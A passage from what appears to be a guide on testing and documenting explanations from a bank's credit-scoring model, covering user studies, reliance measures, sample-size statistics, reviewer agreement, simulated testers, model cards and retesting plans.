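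For realistic tests, Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend using explanations written by people as a demanding baseline. An experienced officer could write her own reasons for 20 refusals. If testers understand hers much better than the software's, the gap shows the bank how much the software's explanations could improve.

### Recruiting testers

Testers should resemble the audience in whatever affects understanding, such as education, first language and experience with credit. The bank's own staff are unsuitable testers because they already know what the letter is supposed to mean. Online panels can be too well educated. In one of the trials described below, 51% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree.

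A good overall result can also hide the fact that many people in one group don't understand the letter. Suppose 87 of 100 testers understand it, but only 12 of the 20 who learned the language as adults do. That is 60% of them, compared with 94% of everyone else. With only 20 people, the true share for this group could be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If the bank wants a more precise estimate, it has to recruit more of them than their share of applicants would suggest.

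The bank should choose testers at random from its officers, because people who volunteer to try new software tend to like new software.

### Choosing what to measure

| Measure | Example | What a good result can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Rated clarity | "How clear is this letter, from 1 to 7?" | Readers who are sure of a wrong interpretation |
| Comprehension questions | "Which entry in the bank's records looks wrong?" | Readers who can find a fact but wouldn't act on it |
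| Predicting the model's output | "Here is another applicant. Will he score above 500?" | People who understand the model but still follow its mistakes |
| Quality of decisions | The share of closed loans that officers decide correctly | Gains on easy cases that cover up losses on hard ones |
| Appropriate reliance | The same decisions, split by whether the score was right | Little, but the bank needs cases with known outcomes |

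Good comprehension questions are based on the explanation's purpose. Shanklin and colleagues write that American refusal notices are meant to educate consumers by showing them where their application fell short, so that they can improve it or correct errors. The notices are also meant to prevent discrimination, they write. The bank could therefore ask testers to name the main problem, find the false entry and say what they would do about it. It could also give some testers a letter that mentions age and see whether they notice that they may have grounds for a complaint.

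Other questions should test whether readers draw false conclusions. Günther and colleagues list assumptions that applicants tend to make about a counterfactual, and each can become a test item. For our bank, we could ask testers, "You lower your debt payments to 24% of your income, but you also change jobs. Will the bank approve you next year?" The right answer is that nobody can tell from the letter. A tester who answers "yes" has misread the letter, even if they found it easy to read.

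*Explanation Navigator* (2026) makes a related distinction between understanding the model and understanding the explanation. Asking people to predict the model's output tests whether they understand the model, but an explanation can reveal the answer. If the screen shows the average score of 560 and all the SHAP shares, testers can get 485 just by adding them up. The bank should let testers study explained cases first, and then have them predict scores for new applicants without seeing any shares.

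Fidelity tests can't replace testing explanations with people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) discusses earlier research in which, on some datasets, people understood less when explanations were more correct, possibly because those explanations were also more complicated.

For officers, appropriate reliance is the measure that matters most. Suppose they decide 100 closed loans, and following the score would be right for 80 of them (invented figures):

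| | Follow the score when it is right (80 loans) | Follow it when it is wrong (20 loans) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 68 | 8 | 68 + 12 = 80 |
| Score with explanation | 74 | 14 | 74 + 6 = 80 |

The officers make as many correct decisions as before, and they would probably say in a survey that they like the new screen. But they now catch 6 of the 20 errors instead of 12. If the bank uses officers to catch errors, the explanation has made its oversight worse.

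### Why people like explanations they haven't understood

Ratings are popular because they are easy to collect, and they are nearly always positive. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated charts that explain AI systems, with and without a text written by a language model. With the text, people felt they understood the charts better and trusted them more. Neither rating shows whether they could answer a question about a chart.

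*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a system after reading its explanations, but did poorly when they had to predict its decisions in new cases. It connects this to older work by Rozenblit and Keil, in which people were confident that they knew how everyday objects such as zips worked until someone asked them to explain it step by step.

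Readers take the ease of reading a fluent explanation as a sign that they have understood it, and reading alone doesn't correct them. They also stop looking for other reasons once they have a plausible one, so an applicant who reads "your debt is too high" may never look at the missed payment wrongly attributed to him. The remedy is to ask the comprehension questions before the rating. The bank then also learns how many applicants were both confident and wrong, and so won't ask for help.

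Preference questions have the same weakness. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) gave people pairs of messages about a loan and asked which was more useful to the customer. In one pair, both messages told a rejected applicant that even a much smaller loan would have been refused, and one added "because your Age is 57". Choosing the longer message doesn't show whether someone thinks a younger applicant would have got the loan, or whether that belief is correct.

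Trust can survive without comprehension in real life as well. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a field trial in which people used an algorithm to choose which projects to fund. One participant reported that some people hadn't understood that smaller projects need fewer points than larger ones. Participants often still trusted the process to be fair, and some praised the professional facilitation. They may have been right to trust it, but a bank that measured only trust in a similar case would conclude that its explanations had worked, even if some people hadn't understood them.

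Interviews and focus groups have a different limit. They show what people say they want, which can differ from how they act (Werz, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2024, *Explainability as a Means for Transparency?*).

### A group without the explanation

Testers who can name the main reason for a bank's refusal may not have learned it from the letter. Anyone who sees that an applicant spends half his income on debt can guess why the bank refused him. The bank should therefore show the same finances to another group without giving reasons, and compare the results. Suppose 87% of the testers who read the letter name the main reason. If 60% of the other group guess it, the letter adds 27 percentage points, but if 84% do, it adds only 3.

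The bank should assign officers to groups at random. If it instead compares this year's officers, who have explanations, with last year's, who didn't, the result will also reflect an extra year of experience and a different economy.

For officers, the comparison group should still see the score and the probability of default, since the bank would show those anyway. This is a harder test, because the explanation has to improve on what officers do with those figures alone. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes research in which people and AI together did better than the AI alone, but explanations added no significant improvement over displaying the model's confidence.

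Small differences need large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 80% to 87%, the bank needs about 440 people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.87 × 0.13) / 0.07² ≈ 437

People the bank has actually refused can't be in the group that gets no reasons, because they may be legally entitled to them. They can take part in a comparison of two complete letters. Everyone else should work with invented cases or with closed cases that the bank has anonymized.

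### How many testers have to pass

Suppose the bank wants to show that more than 80% of applicants would understand the letter. Finding that 81 out of 100 people understand it isn't enough, because a letter that only 80% of applicants understand would get a result of 81 or more almost half the time.

The usual approach is to set the pass mark so high that a letter with a true share of 80% would reach it at most 5% of the time. If X is the number of testers who pass, the chance of at least k passes is

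P(X ≥ k) = Σ<sub>i=k</sub><sup>100</sup> C(100, i) × 0.8<sup>i</sup> × 0.2<sup>100−i</sup>

where C(100, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from 100. For k = 86 this is 8.0%, and for k = 87 it is 4.7%. So at least 87 of 100 have to pass. (The two-sided 95% interval from the bank's statistical tests is a little stricter and would require 88.)

The bank also needs to know how often a good letter would succeed. Putting 0.9 and 0.1 into the formula in place of 0.8 and 0.2 gives 88%. In other words, a letter that 90% of applicants understand still fails about one time in eight. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives this:

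| Testers | Pass mark | Chance of success if 85% understand | If 90% understand | If 95% understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 22% | 62% | 96% |
| 100 | 87 | 35% | 88% | over 99% |
| 200 | 170 | 55% | 99% | over 99% |

The bank's earlier plan to test the letter on 50 people and require 45 to name the main reason is therefore a proper test of the 80% claim, but it has a more than one-in-three chance of rejecting a letter that 90% of people understand. Meeting the plan's other target, that 40 of the 50 notice the false missed payment, would support only the weaker claim that more than two-thirds of applicants would notice it.

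At 300 refusals a month, an 80 percent threshold leaves up to 60 people a month with a letter they don't understand, and the bank should explain why it accepts that.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before testing starts, the bank should write down the main question, the right answers, the pass mark, the number of testers and the reasons for excluding anyone. Researchers call this *preregistration* when they file the plan with a public registry.

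Excluding testers is the easiest way to inflate a pass rate by accident. Suppose 84 of 100 testers pass, which is too few to meet the standard. Someone notices that six of the 16 who failed finished in under two minutes, and removes them for not paying attention. The letter now meets the standard, with 84 of 94 passing. But real applicants skim letters too, and nobody checked how many of the 84 were just as quick. An exclusion rule has to apply to all testers, whatever they answered.

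A plan also separates what the bank set out to test from what it noticed afterwards. If the letter fails overall but does well with people under 30, the bank has a reason to run another test, but it can't record the result as if it had predicted it.

### What recent trials found

The clearest recent evidence on how explanations affect decisions comes from *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 320 people predicted either whether a person in census data earned above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. Each participant made 20 decisions and found out after each one whether it was correct.

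The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but the neutral explanation significantly increased how often people followed the AI, compared with the prediction alone. Much of the increase seems to have come from cases where the AI was wrong, as in the invented example of the 100 loans. Participants who saw only the prediction were better at telling the AI's good advice from its bad advice.

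Marusich and colleagues had preregistered the comparisons of accuracy and reliance, but they looked at right and wrong predictions separately only afterwards, so that part of the evidence is strongly suggestive rather than conclusive. In their plan, they had also expected reliance to rise with persuasiveness, but it levelled off with the most extreme explanations, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. An explanation can therefore mislead without being pushy.

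A language model can write an equally good argument for a right prediction and a wrong one. When it does, a reader who finds the argument convincing learns nothing about whether to follow the prediction.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but it found no evidence that they helped people distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. These results are compatible. In the example of the 100 loans, if an explanation makes officers follow the score five percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, they gain four correct decisions and lose one. Appropriate reliance rises by three points, although the officers have become no better at spotting errors. A bank that reports this measure should always show separately how often officers follow correct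 scores and how often they override wrong ones.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles, answering once after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing its explanation. This is a good design because it isolates what the explanation adds. The explanations had no measurable effect on accuracy. When the AI was wrong, 34% of answers were correct before the explanation and 34% after. When it was right, the share fell from 65% to 62%. The study was too small to rule much out, though. Its estimate of how differently explanations work for right and wrong predictions has an interval that includes sizeable effects in both directions.

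Explanations seem to work better when people can check them. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let readers open the analysis behind a chatbot's claim about data. In one experiment, people tended to judge correct claims as more accurate with citations than with no explanation. In another, they judged incorrect claims as less accurate with citations than with either program code or no explanation. The bank wants both effects, but the experiments measured belief, and an officer might doubt a claim and still approve the loan.

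*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a related finding from 208 people who checked facts with an AI's help. Those who said they relied on the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who said they relied on it less tended to use the underlying evidence. This doesn't show that evidence makes people more independent, since people who are already independent may be the ones who look for evidence.

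*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers the best account of why results vary so much. It reanalyses two earlier studies to estimate how much an ideal decision-maker could have gained from each explanation. All three explanations improved people's decisions when detecting deceptive texts. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations contained hardly anything they didn't already know, so it is unsurprising that their decisions didn't improve.

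Designers should first run a pilot without explanations to see where people go wrong, then choose explanations that supply the information people missed. For example, telling officers about high debt won't improve their decisions if they already notice it, but a note that an income figure is two years old might help if they overlook its age.

The bank can't tell from this evidence exactly what its own officers will do. Marusich and colleagues' participants received $5 and had no borrower in front of them. Unlike officers, they also learned immediately whether they were right, and few studies have examined how people learn from such feedback. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) could draw on only ten studies that gave people feedback during the main task.

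### Earlier experiments

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. The AI's help improved participants' decisions, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments on the effects of transparency, with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model had either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. All groups saw the same predictions, so any difference between them had to come from how the model was presented.

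People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. Yet they followed that output no more closely than people shown an eight-feature black box followed theirs, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate. So the bank can't treat people's ability to predict a model's output as proof that they make good decisions with it.

More worryingly, people who could see the model's weights corrected one of its mistakes less than those who couldn't. The model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it gave bathrooms a large weight. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment. In the last experiment, they highlighted unusual apartments for some participants, and the difference essentially disappeared. That supports the bank's layered screen for officers,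 which shows such warnings first.

One of the experiments also asked for an estimate before people saw the model. This made it possible to calculate the *weight of advice*:

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the final estimate. If an officer puts the risk of default at 30%, sees the model's 10% and settles on 20%, the weight is 10/20 = 0.5. This measures how much the advice moved her, but not whether it should have. People who saw the model's weights were also better at correcting its errors in this experiment than in the previous two, possibly because they had looked at the apartment first. The bank could try asking officers for a provisional decision before showing them the score, at least for borderline cases.

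Technical experts misread explanations too. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues showed 197 data scientists charts from either SHAP or an additive model. About half saw charts in which the researchers had swapped the feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it just as ready for use as the others did. Only 5.6% of participants could accurately explain the scores in the charts for individual predictions, and 55% didn't understand them at all. Auditors and developers who say that a chart is clear should have to answer questions about it, as everyone else does.

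*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval: 0.07 to 0.39). The comparison is with the better of the two, so this doesn't mean that AI advice makes people worse. The combination outperformed the better of the two when that was the person, and underperformed it when that was the AI. The bank should therefore measure how well the officers alone, the score alone, and both together perform on the same loans. If the score alone does best, improving the explanations may not be the first priority.

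### Expert reviewers

Some qualities of an explanation need an expert's judgement. A lawyer can tell whether a letter meets Article 86, and an experienced lender can tell whether a reason makes financial sense. But their opinions can't replace testing the explanation with applicants, because experts know too much to notice what applicants would find confusing.

In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts judged explanations of a credit decision, including a rule that began "IF checking_account <= 0.16". They rated how well they understood the decision on a five-step scale from "Not at all" to "Very well" and said what information was missing. The question about missing information is valuable because experts know what should be there. The rating, however, records only how well they felt they understood the decision.

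The bank can make reviews more reliable with a scoring guide that says what earns each mark. An item such as "Names a specific item in the applicant's data: yes or no" is more reliable than "The reasons are clear: 1 to 5", because reviewers may each define "clear" differently. The way Kaur and colleagues graded written answers is a useful model. They marked an answer as accurate if it explained what the values in a chart represented, partially accurate if it was correct but incomplete, and superficially accurate if it only repeated the label. For the letter, a tester who writes "my score was too low" would get the lowest of these marks.

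Reviewers also shouldn't know which software or which colleague produced an explanation, or whether the model turned out to be right about the borrower. If they know that a refused applicant later defaulted elsewhere, they will find more merit in the reasons for the refusal.

Two reviewers should mark the same explanations independently, so that the bank can see whether the guide works. Suppose they each judge 100 letters as adequate or inadequate (invented figures):

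| | Reviewer B: adequate | Reviewer B: inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: adequate | 85 | 5 |
| Reviewer A: inadequate | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 letters, which sounds excellent. But each of them approves 90% of the letters, so even if they ticked boxes at random at that rate, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance they cover:

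κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so 0.44 is mediocre. It is this low because the reviewers agreed on only five of the 15 letters that at least one of them objected to.

Kappa depends on the mix of cases. If half the letters were bad and the reviewers still agreed on 90, with each approving 50, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.8. The bank should therefore put enough flawed letters into the sample and report the whole table along with kappa. It might require a kappa of at least 0.7 (an invented target) before using the marks.

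Reviewers have to reach this figure before they talk to each other, because any two people can reach full agreement if they talk for long enough. Discussing disagreements afterwards is a good way to settle the final marks and improve the guide.

### Language models as stand-in testers

Testing with people is slow, and a language model could play the applicant instead. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested this idea most broadly, in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. They ran 14 models through adapted versions of five published human studies and compared how models and people ranked different kinds of explanation. The average rank correlation was 0.65.

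This is encouraging, but less so than it sounds. Three of the studies compared only three conditions, and a random order of three items correlates positively with the human order half the time. In one of these studies, which measured how well explanations helped physicians and other health workers improve a model, Claude 4.8 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet both had correlations of −0.5, closer to the reverse of the human order than to the order itself. The study closest to our bank asked how willing a refused borrower would be to follow various pieces of advice. All 14 models sensibly preferred advice that required smaller changes, but the correlation there is between willingness and the size of the change, so it doesn't test whether the models would rank specific pieces of advice as people do.

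Kenny and colleagues also explain when a simulation should rank letters in the same order as real people would. The models' scores may be wrong, as long as they are wrong by similar amounts. Suppose 90% of people understand letter A and 70% understand letter B, while the simulated testers score 98% and 95% (invented figures). The errors are 8 and 25 points. They differ by 17 points, which is less than the real gap of 20, so the simulation still ranks A first. If 86% of people but 99% of simulated testers understand a letter C, its error is 13 points. That differs from A's error by 5 points, which is more than the real gap of 4, so the simulation wrongly ranks C above A.

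Simulated testers are therefore most useful for comparing drafts that differ a lot. The bank can't use them to find out whether 80% of applicants would understand a letter, because a model that can easily interpret contracts will correctly interpret almost any letter the bank writes. Kenny and colleagues ran into this problem when models classified texts so well without explanations that adding them could improve the results only a little.

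Running the model more times doesn't solve this problem either. Kenny and colleagues found that 100 responses were usually enough for a stable ranking, but this means only that the model would give the same ranking again, not that people would agree with it. A thousand answers from one model are more like a thousand answers from one person than a survey of a thousand people. Giving each simulated tester a different biography adds variety, but not necessarily the variety found among real people. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found hints of bias and a lack of depth that kept the model from simulating them accurately.

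It is reasonable to try out an experiment on simulated participants before running it with people, as *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) does with groups of 50. The simulated participants may reveal that a question has two right answers or that the finances in an example don't add up. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models to test explanations on a large scale, but it too says that these tests don't replace studies with real people.

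The bank might have six drafts of its letter and money for one study with 100 people. It could use several different models as simulated testers of all six, drop the drafts that every model ranks lowest, and have its staff choose from the rest. It should also include a seventh draft that it knows is bad, such as one that gives the wrong main reason. If the models don't rank that draft clearly last, the bank should ignore their rankings of the other six.

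## Documenting the case, judging it and keeping it current

By now the bank knows how well its explanations work, but an outside assessor doesn't. She wasn't there when the bank set its targets or recruited its testers, so she can rely only on what she can trace in the bank's file. For each objective, she needs to find the criterion, the method, the test, the result, any deviation from the target and the remaining risk. One row for each audience might look like this (all results are invented):

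| Audience and objective | Criterion | Method and test | Result | Deviation and remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit officer: the main reason on her screen is true, even when the model is wrong | Moving the main reason to a typical value raises the score in at least 90% of cases, both when the model was right and when it was wrong | SHAP, tested on 200 past loans | Model right: 166 of 170. Model wrong: 22 of 30 | **Failed** where the model was wrong. Unacceptable without the measures below |
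| Applicant: he can find an error in the data behind his refusal | More than 80% of applicants would find it (pass mark: 87 of 100) | Refusal letter, in which 100 lay testers look for a false missed payment | 87 of 100 | Met, but only 12 of the 20 testers who learned the language as adults found it. Acceptable for six months while the bank prepares translations |
| Public: outsiders can see how the system treats different groups | The yearly page has all seven planned items, and every figure matches the logs | Yearly page, which an employee from outside the lending department recalculates | All items present, all figures match | None. The page shows differences between groups but not their causes. Acceptable |
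| Outside auditor: she can recompute any score from the past five years | All 200 randomly chosen scores match within two working days | Archive of models and inputs, from which she recalculates the scores | 200 of 200 | None. A few archived scores could still be faulty. Negligible |

The failure needs its own entry, because "Fidelity target largely met (188 of 200)" would be accurate but hide the problem. A better entry might read: "In 8 of the 30 cases the model got wrong, changing the main reason did not raise the score. In 6 of these, the applicant had two problems, and either one was enough for the penalty. From 1 April, the software will rerun the model before it displays a main reason, and will display 'no single main reason' if the score does not rise. Until then, a second officer reviews every borderline refusal. The head of lending approved this on 12 February. We will retest by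 30 April."

The correction makes the original criterion too easy to meet, because every reason shown on the screen has already passed the test. The bank could now meet its target by showing hardly any reasons, so before the retest it should add a criterion, such as requiring a main reason for at least 85% of borderline applications.

The bank also has to judge the remaining risks together, because several of them can affect the same person. Suppose a false main reason persuades an officer to confirm a refusal, and the letter repeats that reason to an applicant who reads the language poorly and misses the real error. Each risk might look acceptable on its own, but neither the officer's review nor the letter has protected this applicant. The file should also record where transparency makes something else worse, such as the extra damage a data leak could do because the bank keeps five years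 of logs.

### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Few people other than assessors will read the whole file. Developers have three common types of shorter document for everyone else.

A *datasheet* describes a dataset. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet listing their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A datasheet for the bank's loan records would explain why and how the bank collected them, what they contain and what they are suitable for. Its main readers are people who might train or test a model on the data. They need to know, for example, that the records cover only loans the bank granted.

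A *model card* describes a trained model in one or two pages. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed sections including intended use, data, performance measures, results and ethical considerations. They hoped the card would serve readers from developers to policymakers, and even affected people, who might use it to seek a remedy. That is optimistic for a single document, since a rejected applicant would get little from a page of accuracy figures.

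The most valuable part of their proposal is to report results for combinations of groups. Their example is a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges pointed out that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women were White secretaries, and the Black people were men who worked in its factories.

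A credit model can hide the same pattern. Suppose, using invented figures, that it misjudges 18% of loans to younger women and older men but only 2% of loans to older women and younger men, and that the four groups are equally large. The error rate is then 10% for women, men, younger people and older people, so a card with one row for each would show no difference.

A *system card* covers the model and everything around it. The bank's would include the threshold of 500, the rule that refuses anyone with an open insolvency, and the officers' power to override scores. An explanation card covers only a single decision. Large AI developers publish documents similar to system cards for their new models, but the documents emphasise different things. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5 had the most extensive sections on safety tests,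 while Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised the model's environmental footprint and fine-tuning. They consider many system cards too general to act on.

### One set of facts, several documents

If different teams write these documents separately, the documents will soon contradict each other. It is safer to record each fact once and draw every document from the same record. The four levels of ISO/IEC's transparency taxonomy, ISO/IEC 12792:2025, are a useful checklist of facts to record:

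- **Context:** effects on society and the environment, including labour practices and consumers' needs
- **System:** intended purposes, limitations, recommended and precluded uses, risk management, inputs and outputs, logging, and comparisons with alternatives
- **Model:** the type of technology, the features it uses, the training procedure and settings, the computing costs and how correct its outputs are
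- **Dataset:** where the data came from, how people prepared it, its biases and limits, and who maintains it

ISO/IEC 12792 lists what an organisation can disclose but doesn't require it to disclose everything. Some items don't apply to every system, and others may be inappropriate to release, such as proprietary source code or what individual data labellers earned. Organisations may also weigh the benefits of each disclosure against its drawbacks. A bank that says it "follows ISO/IEC 12792" therefore tells an assessor very little unless it also explains why it left items out.

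Suppose the bank's record contains this invented fact: only 3% of the training loans went to people with less than two years of credit history, and the model's AUC is 66 for them, compared with 75 overall. Each audience needs a different version:

| Reader | What the document contains |
|---|---|
| Auditor | The number of loans, their sources and dates, and both AUC figures with their intervals |
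| Credit officer | A warning on the first screen: "Short credit history. The score is less reliable." |
| Applicant | "Our system is less reliable for people with a short credit history. You can ask another officer to look at your case." |
| Public | The refusal and default rates for this group |

If retraining raises the AUC for this group to 74, the bank changes the record and can see which four texts need updating. Software can insert the new figures, but a person has to decide whether the warning is still justified.

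*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a working version of this idea for AI test results. The system keeps a single record of each result and displays it differently for researchers and policy readers. It also links each score to the exact test, subset and measure used to produce it. The bank could likewise link a statement such as "94% of our explanations are right" to the model version, the explanation method, the sample of 200 loans and the separate results for cases the model got wrong.

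The taxonomy also lets one organisation refer to another's documentation. For its chatbot, the bank can refer to the vendor's description of the language model and write its own description of the system around it. It can leave out the vendor's advice on uses unrelated to banking. The reference should name a dated version, because the vendor may later change the model or the document.

Even complete documents may not be enough to answer a question that involves several systems. *Transparency as Answerability* (2026) treats transparency as a relationship between the information a role needs and the answers a system can provide. Suppose an applicant asks whether the bank refused him because its software misread his payslip. The vendor has documented the payslip reader, the developers the credit model, and the lending department the officers' work. If nobody recorded which income figure passed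 from one to the next, the bank can't use the three documents to answer him. The bank should therefore test its documentation with real questions as well as check that every section is there.

### What documentation leaves out in practice

The largest studies are of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed all 32,111 model cards they found there in October 2022. Fewer than half of the site's models had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations, 15% on evaluation and 2% on environmental impact. Developers who reported results tended to give overall figures, which can hide errors for particular groups.

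There has been little sign of improvement since. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used software to turn the public information on 97,940 models into standardised inventories. Technical limitations appeared in 17% of the inventories and safety risks in 10%. The two studies chose models and searched for limitations differently, so the identical 17% is partly a coincidence, but it makes a large improvement unlikely.

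Some of the inventory figures reflect how the software extracts information more than what developers disclose. "Intended use" is missing from all 97,940 inventories, which is implausible given that Mamirov and colleagues found that roughly 60% of 100 model cards covered out-of-scope uses. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the software's extraction method may affect which fields appear. Information may also be in a linked paper or web page. *ES-Trace* (2026), an audit of ethical disclosures for models that write code, recovered some apparently missing information by following such links, but still found labour practices and environmental impact underreported.

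A completed field can also contain no useful information. Nearly every inventory had a description of the model, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight foundation models. All but two had a model card, and three-quarters of the models had fields about safety. But the safety sections often contained only general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", with no details of how anyone had tested the model or when it failed.

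*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), which checked 500 model cards by hand, found only a weak link between how complete a card was and how well the model performed, so readers can't assume that a well-documented model works well. They also can't assume that a popular model has a thorough card, because the number of downloads had essentially no relationship with how much the cards covered.

Test results are often impossible to repeat. Reuel and colleagues collected more than 100,000 results, and 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and tests, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. An assessor therefore has good reason to repeat a few of the bank's tests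 herself.

These studies cover public models whose developers mostly document them voluntarily, so the percentages don't predict what a bank's file will contain. The tools that trained the models automatically wrote about 85% of the environmental sections in the 2022 cards. The bank can likewise have its software fill in version numbers, dates and sample sizes, which leaves staff more time for the limitations, which need judgement.

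### How an assessor reads the file

Buscemi and colleagues separate controls from tests, and they distinguish four things that evidence can be about: the data, the model, the organisation's processes and the final product. An assessor could begin by sorting the evidence into a grid, with columns for controls and tests and a row for each of the four subjects. She would then quickly notice if, for example, a bank's file contained a dozen tests of the model but no tests of the letters the bank sends. An empty cell isn't always a defect, but the bank should be able to explain it.

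She should then choose a few results herself and trace them back to the raw data. For the applicant's row, she could ask for the answers of all 100 testers and mark 20 of them without seeing the bank's marks. She could also pick 20 letters from last month and compare the reasons in them with the logs. Along the way, she should watch for signs of weak evidence:

| Sign | What she can check |
|---|---|
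| The bank wrote the criteria after the tests | The date and digital fingerprint of each version of the criteria. A target of 78% beside a result of 79% deserves a question |
| The testers don't resemble the audience | Recruitment records, including how many testers work in lending |
| An average hides failures | Separate results for cases the model got wrong, for unfamiliar applications and for smaller groups |
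| The bank considered only one explanation method | Results for the methods it rejected, on the same cases |
| The evidence is about an older model | Whether the fingerprint in the test log matches the model in service |
| The text would fit any system | Whether "may be less accurate for some groups" names a group and a figure |

A file with no failures should also make her curious. Even good explanations can fail a test by chance, so a bank that ran 20 tests would normally report at least one failure. The bank may have been lucky or used very large samples, but it may also have repeated tests until they passed. She should ask for a list of every test the bank started, including those it abandoned.

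The failure in the officer's row, on the other hand, counts in the bank's favour as evidence of honest testing, though it doesn't make the false reasons acceptable. An assessor could reasonably approve the system until the retest, on condition that second officers really review borderline refusals, which she can check in the logs. If they agree with every refusal within ten seconds, they aren't really reviewing the cases, and she should withdraw her approval.

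### What to retest when something changes

Smith and colleagues point out that static documents capture a moment in the life of a system that keeps changing. According to Mamirov and colleagues, major changes to a model rarely lead to an update of its documentation. The bank's file can go out of date in two ways: the explanations may no longer meet the requirements, or the requirements themselves may change. For both, the bank should decide in advance how often to look, how large a change requires action and what the action will be. Things that change faster need shorter intervals. An invented plan might be:

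| What the bank watches | Interval | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the explanations | At every retraining, and at least every six months | Any criterion no longer met | Keep or restore the previous version, or hide the affected explanations, until a retest succeeds |
| Unfamiliar applications | Monthly | Their share doubles | Test the explanations on these applications |
| Laws and standards | Quarterly | Any change to a duty the file refers to | Revise the criteria, then the documents |
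| Needs of officers and applicants | Yearly survey, plus monthly review of their questions | One in ten questions is about the same thing | Revise the screen or letter and test it again |
| New explanation methods and readable models | Yearly | One meets a target that the bank had considered out of reach | Compare it with the current method |

The bank doesn't have to repeat every test after every change. What it must repeat depends on what the change could affect:

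| Change | Test again | Earlier results that still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with the same 20 features | Direction, stability, calibration, warnings about unfamiliar applications, counterfactuals, reproducing scores, comparison with a readable model | Whether people understand the letter, if it uses the same kinds of reasons |
| A new feature | All of the above, and whether people understand the new reason | Very few |
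| Threshold raised from 500 to 510 | Counterfactuals, figures in the letters, refusal rates for each group | Calibration, and the direction and stability of the reasons |
| New version of the SHAP software | Sanity check, direction, stability, reproducing old reasons | Calibration and reproducing scores |
| New wording in the letter | Whether people understand it | All statistical tests |

After retraining, the bank should also run the old and new models on the same 1,000 recent applications. Suppose 38 decisions change, and the main reason changes for 160 applicants, or 16% (invented figures). If the bank set its limit at 10%, it now has to tell its officers about the change and repeat their trial, because their experience with the old model may mislead them.

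The bank also needs to deal with letters it sent before the model changed. Suppose 258 of last month's letters advised applicants on how to reach 500, and that advice would still work under the new model for 206 of them. The other 52 people, or 20%, may spend months paying off debt without reaching 500. The letter's statement that the advice "is not a promise" may protect the bank, but it doesn't help these applicants much. The bank could have an officer review any new application from someone who followed its advice and still scored below 500.

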